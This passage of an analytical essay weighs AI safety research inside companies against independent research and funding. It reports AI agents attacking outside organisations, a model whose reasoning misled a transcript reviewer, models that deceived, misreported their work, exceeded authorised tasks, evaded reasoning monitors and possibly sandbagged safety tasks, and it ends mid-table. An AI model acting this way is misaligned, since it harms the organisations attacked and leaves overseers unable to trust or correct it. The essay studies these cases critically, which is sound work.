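The 65% is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agent was optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that produced the figure. The researchers didn't check whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

Donors and chipmakers can give outsiders computing power, as NVIDIA has promised to do in Britain. That would be enough to run experiments like the main tests many times. But it wouldn't give outsiders an unfinished frontier model to train, so the argument about computing power is strongest when combined with the argument about access. A rich employer also doesn't guarantee its safety researchers a large share of its computing power.

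### Getting research into products

Researchers inside an AI company who find a better way to train models can build it into the company's next model, while outside researchers have to persuade a company to use it. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used the incident to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

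OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, less than eight weeks after the hack. OpenAI says it made alignment changes throughout development, from the choice of training data to the way it graded the model's behaviour. An outsider could have designed a similar test but couldn't have made those changes.

The problem may remain despite a score of zero on OpenAI's own test. Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, Mint reported. The test involved supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other organisations rely on. Astra may have learned to respect the limits in one kind of exercise but not in all of them.

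Critics can also argue that OpenAI would have done this work anyway. Few businesses would give their accounts to an agent that ignores instructions, and OpenAI used the test in its launch announcement to persuade customers that they could delegate more to Astra. Making agents easier to trust also helps companies sell them, which raises the problem of capability spillover.

Karnofsky's argument is a good reply. If a safety method is cheap and customers like it, even companies that care little about catastrophic risk have a reason to copy it. That commercial appeal is good for a researcher who wants the method used everywhere, but it is also a reason for donors to spend their money elsewhere.

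Safeguards that reduce a company's sales are better evidence that safety research matters to it. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. It could have sold them to more customers from the start. Fear of lawsuits or regulation may have influenced the decision too, but without research on what Astra could do, OpenAI wouldn't have known which abilities to restrict.

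### Publishing bad results

Anthropic's report on its four incidents is unflattering in several ways, even though a company that studies its own products has a reason to keep quiet about what it finds. In July the company said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It withdrew that explanation after a deeper investigation, and published the whole Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis.

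Anthropic also reported that the problem wasn't fixed. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. A new system for reviewing transcripts would have missed the original attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the reviewing model to conclude that everything was simulated.

OpenAI also admitted in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that it would probably fail to notice if the model were deliberately underperforming, according to Transformer. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was doing this on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI released the model anyway, so companies that disclose a problem don't always wait for a solution.

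The published failures may also be a selected sample. Anthropic had to notify the organisations that its models had attacked, and any of them could have gone to the press. If a company found ten serious failures and published only the four that outsiders already knew about, readers would see four frank reports and no sign of the other six. This concern is realistic because companies have withheld safety research before.

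But the victims couldn't have known about the gaps in Anthropic's audits and monitoring, which the company also disclosed. Its agreement with METR also makes omissions riskier, since METR can search for incidents that Anthropic left out. A bad result deserves more weight when the company could easily have hidden it and when someone outside the company can check for others.

### Changing what a company does

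OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't because the model had done badly in internal alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

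Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, an improvement customers would have welcomed. Jain said it was hard to make a model persistent enough to get past obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits. OpenAI therefore dropped the planned release of a model that was better in some ways than the one it was selling. Only OpenAI could have made that choice, and few outsiders could have tested the model.

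OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling its predecessor. By then it had cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The release came days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, while OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

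The results for GPT-6.2 make the September decision harder to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons for rejecting GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its reasoning. Mowshowitz therefore argues that similar scores are a bad sign, because they may hide worse behaviour.

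The delay plausibly still helped. GPT-6.1 was clearly worse than its predecessor, while GPT-6.2 mostly matched that predecessor, so OpenAI may have fixed the worst problems in those seven weeks. Without published scores for all three models on the same tests, outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI fixed or how far it lowered its standards.

OpenAI also faced pressure from beyond its safety staff. It was already under scrutiny over the Hugging Face hack, and an agent that misreports its own work is a poor product regardless of one's views on catastrophic risk. The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can delay a release by some weeks, but only weak evidence that safety researchers could stop a release that senior managers badly wanted.

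Anyone deciding whether to join a company to influence it should ask who can block a release, when someone last tried and what happened. An example in which safety staff talked managers out of a release would be much more convincing than one in which everyone already agreed.

### Whether philanthropists should pay

These arguments give a researcher good reasons to consider joining an AI company, but they give a donor much less reason to fund its safety team. If a company plans to spend $100 million on safety research and a foundation offers it another $10 million, managers could respond by moving $9 million of the company's own money to product development. The grant would then add only $1 million of safety research.

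A donor can't easily buy influence either. The $30 million that came with a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017 is about 0.3% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

Donors can do more by helping outsiders use the access that companies give them. For example, someone other than Anthropic has to pay METR's staff while they investigate the four incidents. Donors could also pay independent teams to repeat the August study, since Anthropic has released the software behind it. A good first step would be to test on open models whether the improvements survive further training, which is still unknown.

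OpenAI seems to agree that it can't do all the research itself. The UK government reported that when the company contributed to the Alignment Project, its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions. It would be odd for philanthropists to give money to OpenAI when OpenAI is itself funding outside research.

People are scarcer than money in this field, and donors also influence where those people work. Carlsmith acknowledges that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry most about AI. He lists groupthink and reluctance to criticise the company among the dangers, but he joined anyway because he thought he could do his particular job much better there. Some good researchers might stay outside AI companies if they were offered a secure post for several years, even at a lower salary.

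Paying a company directly still makes sense in a narrow set of cases. A company may refuse to fund work that mostly benefits its competitors, such as turning an internal safety tool into one that everybody can use. A donor could cover the extra cost if the company contributes some of its own money and agrees to publish the tool by a fixed date. Before paying, the donor should ask the company to do the work without outside funding.

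## How company interests can distort safety research

Even honest, careful safety researchers inside AI companies can leave outsiders with a misleading picture. Managers decide which research to fund, which results to release and how to describe them. They also decide how much computing power each team gets and which researchers to keep. If commercial interests influence any of those decisions, the published research may make the company look better than the full body of work would.

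This bias is hard to measure in AI safety, because outsiders can't list the studies a company never published. Medicine has much better data.

### The funding effect in medicine

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor more often than other studies do. Lundh and colleagues (2017) measured it by combining 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. Most of the papers compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

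| How often studies had this feature | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 times | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times | 0.70 to 0.98 |
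| Good blinding, so that knowing who got the treatment can't sway results | 1.25 times | 1.05 to 1.50 |

The harms figure comes from only four papers, and its interval is too wide to be useful. The last row shows, surprisingly, that sponsored studies were better blinded than the others. Lundh and colleagues also found no difference in how well the two groups of studies randomised or followed up their patients. The bias must therefore come from something that a check on methods doesn't detect. For example, a company can test its drug against too low a dose of a rival's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

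Bias may not explain the whole gap. Companies have a reason to run expensive trials only on drugs they already expect to work. Cochrane also rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

With a funding effect of this size, a favourable sponsored study is still evidence that a drug works, but weaker evidence than a favourable independent one. Suppose half of all new drugs work. Suppose also that independent studies reach favourable conclusions on 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, while sponsored studies do so for 90% and 44%. Sponsored studies are then favourable 67% of the time and independent ones 50%, which gives the review's ratio of 1.34. The chance that a drug works is 80% after a favourable independent study and 67% after a favourable sponsored one. An unfavourable sponsored study is stronger evidence than an unfavourable independent one, because it leaves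 a 15% chance that the drug works rather than 20%.

The same reasoning applies to AI safety, but these numbers don't transfer directly because the field has no register of trials and few cases of two teams testing the same product.

### Which questions researchers ask

The clearest evidence about how company interests can affect which questions safety researchers study comes from OpenAI's own leaders. In May 2024, after the heads of the company's long-term safety team resigned, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, described OpenAI's future safety work. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that they put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe.

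*On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen's July 2025 reflections on working at OpenAI. He found many people working on hate speech, biological weapons, self-harm and attacks hidden in a model's input, and fewer working on AI systems that seek power or rapidly improve themselves.

This choice has a respectable scientific reason, since researchers can run experiments on a model that exists. Altman and Brockman wrote that empirical understanding would help show the way forward. The choice also best suits a company with products to sell. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more, but it makes little difference to a funder because the same questions are neglected either way.

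Allegations against Meta go further, although they concern virtual reality, not AI. In September 2025, The Washington Post reported that two current and two former employees had given Congress documents about the company's research on children. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had steered researchers away from collecting evidence that children were using its headsets and being harmed. One former researcher said his manager had ordered him to delete a recording in which a German teenager described an adult propositioning his younger brother.

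Meta said the allegations stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety, and that privacy law required it to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent. The employees' documents are stronger evidence than memory alone, but the employees chose which ones to hand over. Meta's count of approved studies doesn't address the complaint, which is about studies that the lawyers narrowed or that nobody dared to propose.

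Academics face this pressure too. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, where 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of faculty working on ethics, had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. That could include a summer job ten years earlier, so the figures show how common these ties are but not how much they matter.

### Which results get published

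In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The seven current and former researchers it spoke to described stricter vetting, more bureaucracy and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

Much of this protects trade secrets. Márquez writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that one researcher told the Financial Times they couldn't imagine the company now releasing the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Keeping a discovery like that secret doesn't distort safety research, and by the definitions used here it even reduces capability spillover.

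Other restrictions are more worrying. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* summarises claims that managers blocked papers that made Gemini, Google's main AI model, look bad beside its competitors. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily says this was to avoid seeming hostile. If these reports are right, readers missed unfavourable facts about both companies' products.

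DeepMind replied that it still shares a great deal of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed, ITdaily reports. That admission and seven people's similar descriptions of the rules are good evidence that the limits exist. The evidence that these limits suppressed important safety results is much weaker, because no list of blocked papers is public and most of the examples concern performance or competition.

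Accounts from OpenAI conflict. French-Owen wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work on existential risk does get published, but that he may be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. These accounts could all be true if the pressure varies by topic and person, as it would with an informal bias, which is harder to spot than a formal ban.

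*On closed-door AI safety research* reports more favourable accounts of Anthropic from two of its senior researchers. One said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that staff are generally free to publish, but that teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it. Both were describing their own employer, and neither gave figures for how much of its safety research is published.

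### Whether companies hoard safety findings

*On closed-door AI safety research* also argues that companies may keep safety findings to themselves because the findings are valuable. Business customers want reliable models, so a company has an advantage if it alone knows how to stop its agents cheating on tasks. If governments later tighten the rules, a company that can already comply will gain customers while its rivals catch up. A company might also hide a safety method that works but costs too much to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company's own products lack it.

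Companies would do considerable harm by keeping safety research secret. A competitor could release a dangerous model that a hidden technique would have made safer. Several companies could pay for the same experiment. Independent researchers would have to guess what companies had already done, and funders would have to guess whether others would do a project anyway.

Something similar has happened with self-driving cars. In 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry about why companies rarely share crash data. Interviewees treated safety knowledge as a private asset that gave their companies an edge. But self-driving car companies have to show that their cars are safe before they can sell many rides, so safety data has more commercial value for them than it has yet had for chatbot companies.

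Companies may also have innocent reasons for not publishing safety work. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team could spend on the next model. Much safety work is engineering, with no single discovery to report. Publishing a working method for defeating a model's safeguards would help criminals. Some researchers also worry that future models will learn to misbehave from descriptions of misbehaving models in their training data. The person who made the hoarding argument thinks that lack of time and similar causes probably explain most unpublished safety work, and offers hoarding as a possibility to investigate.

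The explanations predict different behaviour, so outsiders with access to the right records could tell them apart:

| What to look at | If the reasons are innocent | If the company is hoarding |
|---|---|---|
| Delays for flattering and unflattering results | About the same | Longer for unflattering ones |
| What happens when a funder pays someone to write up the work | More papers appear | Little changes |
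| Dangerous details | The company shares them privately with government testers or rivals' safety teams | It shares them with nobody |
| Reasons that internal reviewers wrote down | Time, quality or misuse | Competitors, reputation or future regulation |
| Methods too expensive to use | Published like any others | Missing from the public record |

Suppose an auditor under a confidentiality agreement finds 40 finished studies, half of them flattering to the company. If the company has published 16 of the 20 flattering studies (80%) but only six of the other 20 (30%), lack of time can't easily explain the difference. An honest company would gain from such an audit. Companies would have to record every safety study when it begins, as drug companies must for most clinical trials. Otherwise, companies could drop the least welcome studies before an auditor counted them.

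Private sharing between companies is a partial remedy. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. As publicly described, the agreement doesn't appear to cover methods for making models safer, which a company that hoards research would most want to keep to itself.

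### How companies describe results

A study can be published in full and still have a misleading summary. In the Cochrane review, sponsored studies were 17% less likely to have conclusions that matched their results. Most readers of a long safety report see only the summary, so a small change in its wording can matter more than a table missing from the report.

The Washington Post reported that Meta's guidance on sensitive topics suggested that researchers could involve lawyers, which would help keep their messages confidential in court, or describe their findings more vaguely. Words to avoid included "illegal" and "not compliant". A lawyer would call avoiding such words sensible, because an engineer isn't qualified to say what breaks the law, but it would also make a serious finding sound milder to any manager who read it.

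WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two people had left OpenAI's economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Sources told the magazine that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release work on the harm AI might do to jobs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should still discuss hard subjects, but that it also had to build solutions because it was putting AI into the world.

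Kwon's position is reasonable for a business, but it would also delay awkward results, since a problem is usually easier to find than to solve. The former policy researcher at OpenAI described the same hurdle. The evidence for the economics case is one named departure, several anonymous sources and a memo that both sides can cite. It shows a real disagreement, but not that any published figure was wrong. Research on jobs is also at the edge of AI safety.

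The pressure on how results are worded should be greatest when a test result could stop a company from building its next model. Anthropic created that situation for itself in 2023, when it promised to pause the development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped the promise in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

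Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral promises no longer made sense with rivals moving so fast. Chris Painter of METR told the magazine that the change was further evidence that society isn't ready for the risks. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

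When a result would halt a company, everyone who interprets it has a reason to conclude that the model falls just below the threshold. Anthropic's removal of the automatic pause may therefore lead to more candid reports, but those reports now have less power to change anything. The revision shows that a company can withdraw a commitment when keeping it becomes a burden, and that an outsider who relied on it had no way to object. It doesn't show that Anthropic distorted a study.

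### What safety teams receive

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case of a safety team getting too few resources. The company launched the team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

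Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to that amount. It received a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published research on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, according to an April 2026 investigation quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said that most of that power was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed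 that OpenAI kept better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

The promise was so vague that a breach would be hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it at the end. It also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, whereas the New Yorker's sources gave a share of the company's total, which was presumably growing. Even so, 1% to 2% of the total would be less than 5% of the July 2023 amount unless OpenAI's computing power had since grown at least two and a half times as large. Such a low share would clearly be consistent with the promise only if most of the computing power was due at the end.

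In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked OpenAI about its promise to give 20% of its computing power to safety, and what share safety was getting. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the commitment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The reply said the 20% had always been for safety work throughout the company, not for one team, and NDTV (2024) quoted Altman saying the same.

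OpenAI is partly right about the wording. In the original announcement, it called the new team its chief research bet but said it expected many teams to contribute. However, it dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence, and described the team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe. "Safety efforts across the entire company" is far broader. If OpenAI counts work on current products towards the 20%, it could keep the revised promise without doing anything new.

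When Leike and Sutskever resigned, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI moved the team's 25 or so remaining members elsewhere in the company, which Goldman (2024) described as folding the team into broader research efforts. Spreading safety researchers through a company can help them influence its products, but it also leaves no separate team to object that its budget is too small. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the possible benefit seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would put safety first.

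The evidence that the team received far less than 20% is strong, because two groups of reporters heard it from several people and OpenAI has published no figures to contradict them. The reason is less certain. Chips were scarce, and nobody has compared the safety team's refused requests with those of other teams. Office politics may also have mattered. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and lost his influence, though another said it had been there from the start. Commercial interests could have shaped the decision even if money wasn't the motive, since a team without a product always has to compete for chips with teams whose products bring in revenue. ITdaily reports similar priorities at DeepMind, where teams working on Gemini get more resources than research teams.

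### Who stays

Researchers who distrust their employer are more likely to leave, which raises the average level of trust among those who remain. Suppose a company has 30 safety researchers, half of whom are deeply worried about its direction. If 40% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others leave each year, about five worried researchers and 12 others will remain after two years. The worried share will have dropped from 50% to 31%, so a staff survey would suggest growing confidence in the company even though nobody has changed their mind.

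OpenAI lost many safety researchers in 2024. Fortune (2024) named eight who left besides Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit that April after losing trust in the company's leaders, told the magazine that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left. He was a critic of the company, and his estimate depends on whom he counted, but the field is small enough that the named departures alone are a large loss.

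People also leave for other reasons. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, so they weren't rejecting work at AI companies in general, and both stayed in safety research. Rival companies also offered very high pay. Showing that people left or stayed because of their opinions would require knowing what those who stayed believed, and no such data is public.

The terms on which people left are better documented. Kahn reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, was embarrassed by it and had never used it to take anyone's shares. OpenAI later told the senators that it wouldn't enforce its non-disparagement terms unless both sides had agreed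 not to criticise each other.

A threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out. Some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their shares. A researcher with most of their savings in the company could have lost more than several years' salary by publishing one candid blog post. Of the five ways that company interests can distort research, this one has the strongest evidence, because OpenAI confirmed that the clause existed and changed it. But nobody knows how many warnings the clause prevented.

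### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Critics often compare AI companies with the tobacco industry, which spent decades paying for research that cast doubt on the harm of smoking. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) found that 29 of 31 reviews by authors with ties to the industry concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with only 10 of the 75 other reviews.

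Hiscott sees a similar danger in AI. Companies do a large share of the safety research, have become more secretive about it and profit if regulators wait for proof that never arrives. The comparison with tobacco companies holds in that both own the evidence. An AI company knows what its unreleased models did in testing, just as a tobacco company knew what was in its files.

The comparison with tobacco companies fails in two important ways. First, a cigarette company could do little to make its product safe, so honest research could only hurt its business, whereas an AI company can often fix the problems its researchers find and sell a better product. Second, tobacco companies publicly denied the danger, while AI companies publicly warn about it. In April 2025, for example, Google DeepMind published a 145-page paper warning that AI as capable as people could arrive by 2030 and cause severe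 harm (Nolan, 2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*).

But warnings can serve a company's interests. Hiscott offers what she calls a cynical interpretation, in which industry leaders stress the danger so that governments will treat them as the only people able to manage it. A product that might transform the world also sounds like a good investment. The Superalignment announcement included a warning about human extinction, and Leike told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool" for staff. Warnings that serve a company can still be sincere. Leike plainly believed his, and he resigned when the company didn't act on them.

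How much a warning could hurt the company's business is a better guide to how much weight it deserves. A forecast about future AI does little harm, while a test report on a model already on sale could lose customers. In the week DeepMind's long paper appeared, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that normally comes with a new model. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming, but a week later the report still hadn't appeared. OpenAI had also been weeks late with the report for its Deep Research tool. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

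Different staff probably worked on the long paper and the missing report, and haste may explain the delay just as well as a wish to hide bad results would. The missing report would have been more useful than the paper to someone deciding that week whether to use Gemini.

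## What comparisons of company and independent research show

If commercial interests steer safety research, companies and universities should publish noticeably different work. Researchers have counted and sorted papers to look for such a difference. In two other cases, separate organisations examined the same incident or the same models, which shows more directly what outsiders contribute.

### Papers on harm from everyday use

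For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington).

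The researchers found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, a free research database, for terms such as "language model". OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so they also gathered papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which they sorted into eight categories with the language model. They divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

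Companies devoted about 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, and universities about 12%. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues were mainly worried about harm from AI products that people already use. They searched all the papers, not only the safety ones, for words connected with eight high-stakes topics. The percentages for individual topics here follow from their counts:

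| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictiveness | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |
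| Total | 217 (6%) | 67 (4%) |

The totals are slightly lower than the sums of the rows, probably because a few papers match two topics.

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these topics, and they blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. The gap between 4% and 6% only weakly supports that conclusion. If companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 26 more papers on these topics in five years. The difference is probably real, since a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but most of it comes from medicine and misinformation. The remaining topics make up about 3.2% of university papers and 3.5% of company papers. Several of the universities have medical schools, so they would probably study medical AI more than companies do even if companies had no products to protect.

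The figures better fit the narrower claim that companies have more incentive to study problems that affect their customers. Companies published at twice the universities' rate on accuracy, where customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, but at about a third of the universities' rate on misinformation, which often harms people who aren't their customers.

The keyword search was also crude. It counted a paper as medical if the title or abstract included a word such as "hospital" or "clinician", so it could miss a paper about doctors and patients. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. Many of the others may describe new uses for AI.

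Commercial incentives can't directly explain why 94% of university papers also ignored these topics. Strauss and colleagues partly attribute this to companies withholding records of how people use their products, which prevents outsiders from studying the harm. If so, commercial incentives could be limiting research on these topics at both companies and universities, and comparing the two would understate the incentives' effect.

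Universities have other reasons for avoiding the subject, though. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them academics. The main obstacles to research on people were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers also tended to consider such research less valuable. Opening the companies' records would help with access but wouldn't change which methods researchers prefer.

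The low numbers on both sides are more useful to a funder than the difference between them. None of the 22 papers on persuasion, flattery and addictiveness covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Researchers have since started to study this topic, as Bo and colleagues cite large 2025 experiments on emotional reliance. A funder would need a newer count before treating it as neglected.

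### What three companies published

An earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), looked only at companies, to help other funders avoid paying for the same work. Delaney, Guest and Williams, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

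Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about testing for dangerous abilities. The other seven categories had only 11 papers between them. None were about AI control or multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks when AI systems interact.

Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They picked out three areas that had few papers and offered companies little reason to do more:

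- **Model organisms:** small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, so that they can study the problem safely, much as biologists use mice.
- **Multi-agent safety:** preventing harmful competition, collusion or accidents among AI systems.
- **Safety by design:** new kinds of AI that developers could prove safe, or at least check more easily.

For example, a company that builds a deceptive model to study as a model organism may alarm the public, encourage regulation and create evidence for a future lawsuit, and the work won't improve its products.

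Yet Anthropic has published more of this research since then, some of it with Redwood Research. In 2026 Google DeepMind joined other funders in a call for multi-agent safety research. ARIA cancelled its £18 million award for safety by design because it expected companies to do much of the work. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that company staff may care about a problem for reasons that an analysis of profits leaves out. A funder can use their three questions but should ask companies about current plans before relying on the answers.

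The counts also depended on how the study collected papers. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* reports that the study's first version had only 61 papers because faulty code had excluded some. After the correction, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented on a forum post, *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), that the data missed about half of his company's interpretability papers. One of the study's researchers replied that those papers had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link from the company's website. He declined to add them because that would have treated Google DeepMind differently from the other two companies.

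That was a fair way to keep the comparison consistent, but the count was still incomplete. With only 80 papers, a few omissions can make an active topic look neglected.

### Citations and quality

Strauss and colleagues found that company papers were cited far more than university papers, averaging 78 citations each compared with 22. Google DeepMind had 69,453 citations, more than the top four universities combined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

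A few famous papers have a large effect on these totals. The data was missing most of the about 13,000 citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters.

Citation counts make it hard to separate a paper's quality from its fame. A paper about the method behind ChatGPT would attract citations from thousands of people who build chatbots, whether or not it made AI safer. Companies can also publicise their papers to a much larger audience than independent researchers can. A university paper with 20 citations may have persuaded a developer to fix a serious fault, but its citation count wouldn't show that.

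Stein-Perlman called counting papers a crude measure because it ignores their quality. Ryan Greenblatt, now Redwood's chief scientist, argued in the comments that outside researchers had probably contributed more to safety in total, after allowing for quality. He is well placed to judge, but he works for an independent organisation and gave no figures.

None of these counts covered how often other teams can replicate the results, which would be a fairer measure. But outsiders often can't repeat company research. Chesterman and Loy point out that universities struggle to reproduce or challenge results from models that companies keep private.

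A university affiliation doesn't prove that research is independent either. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported in 2026 that about half of the social media studies in leading journals had industry ties, through earlier funding, joint work or employment, and that most of these ties were undisclosed. Neither count of AI papers checked for such ties, so they don't show how many of the "academic" AI safety papers came from people with a stake in the companies.

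### Two accounts of the Hugging Face hack

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and METR each published a long report on how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was joint work with Redwood. Forlini (2026) compared the two reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

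| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
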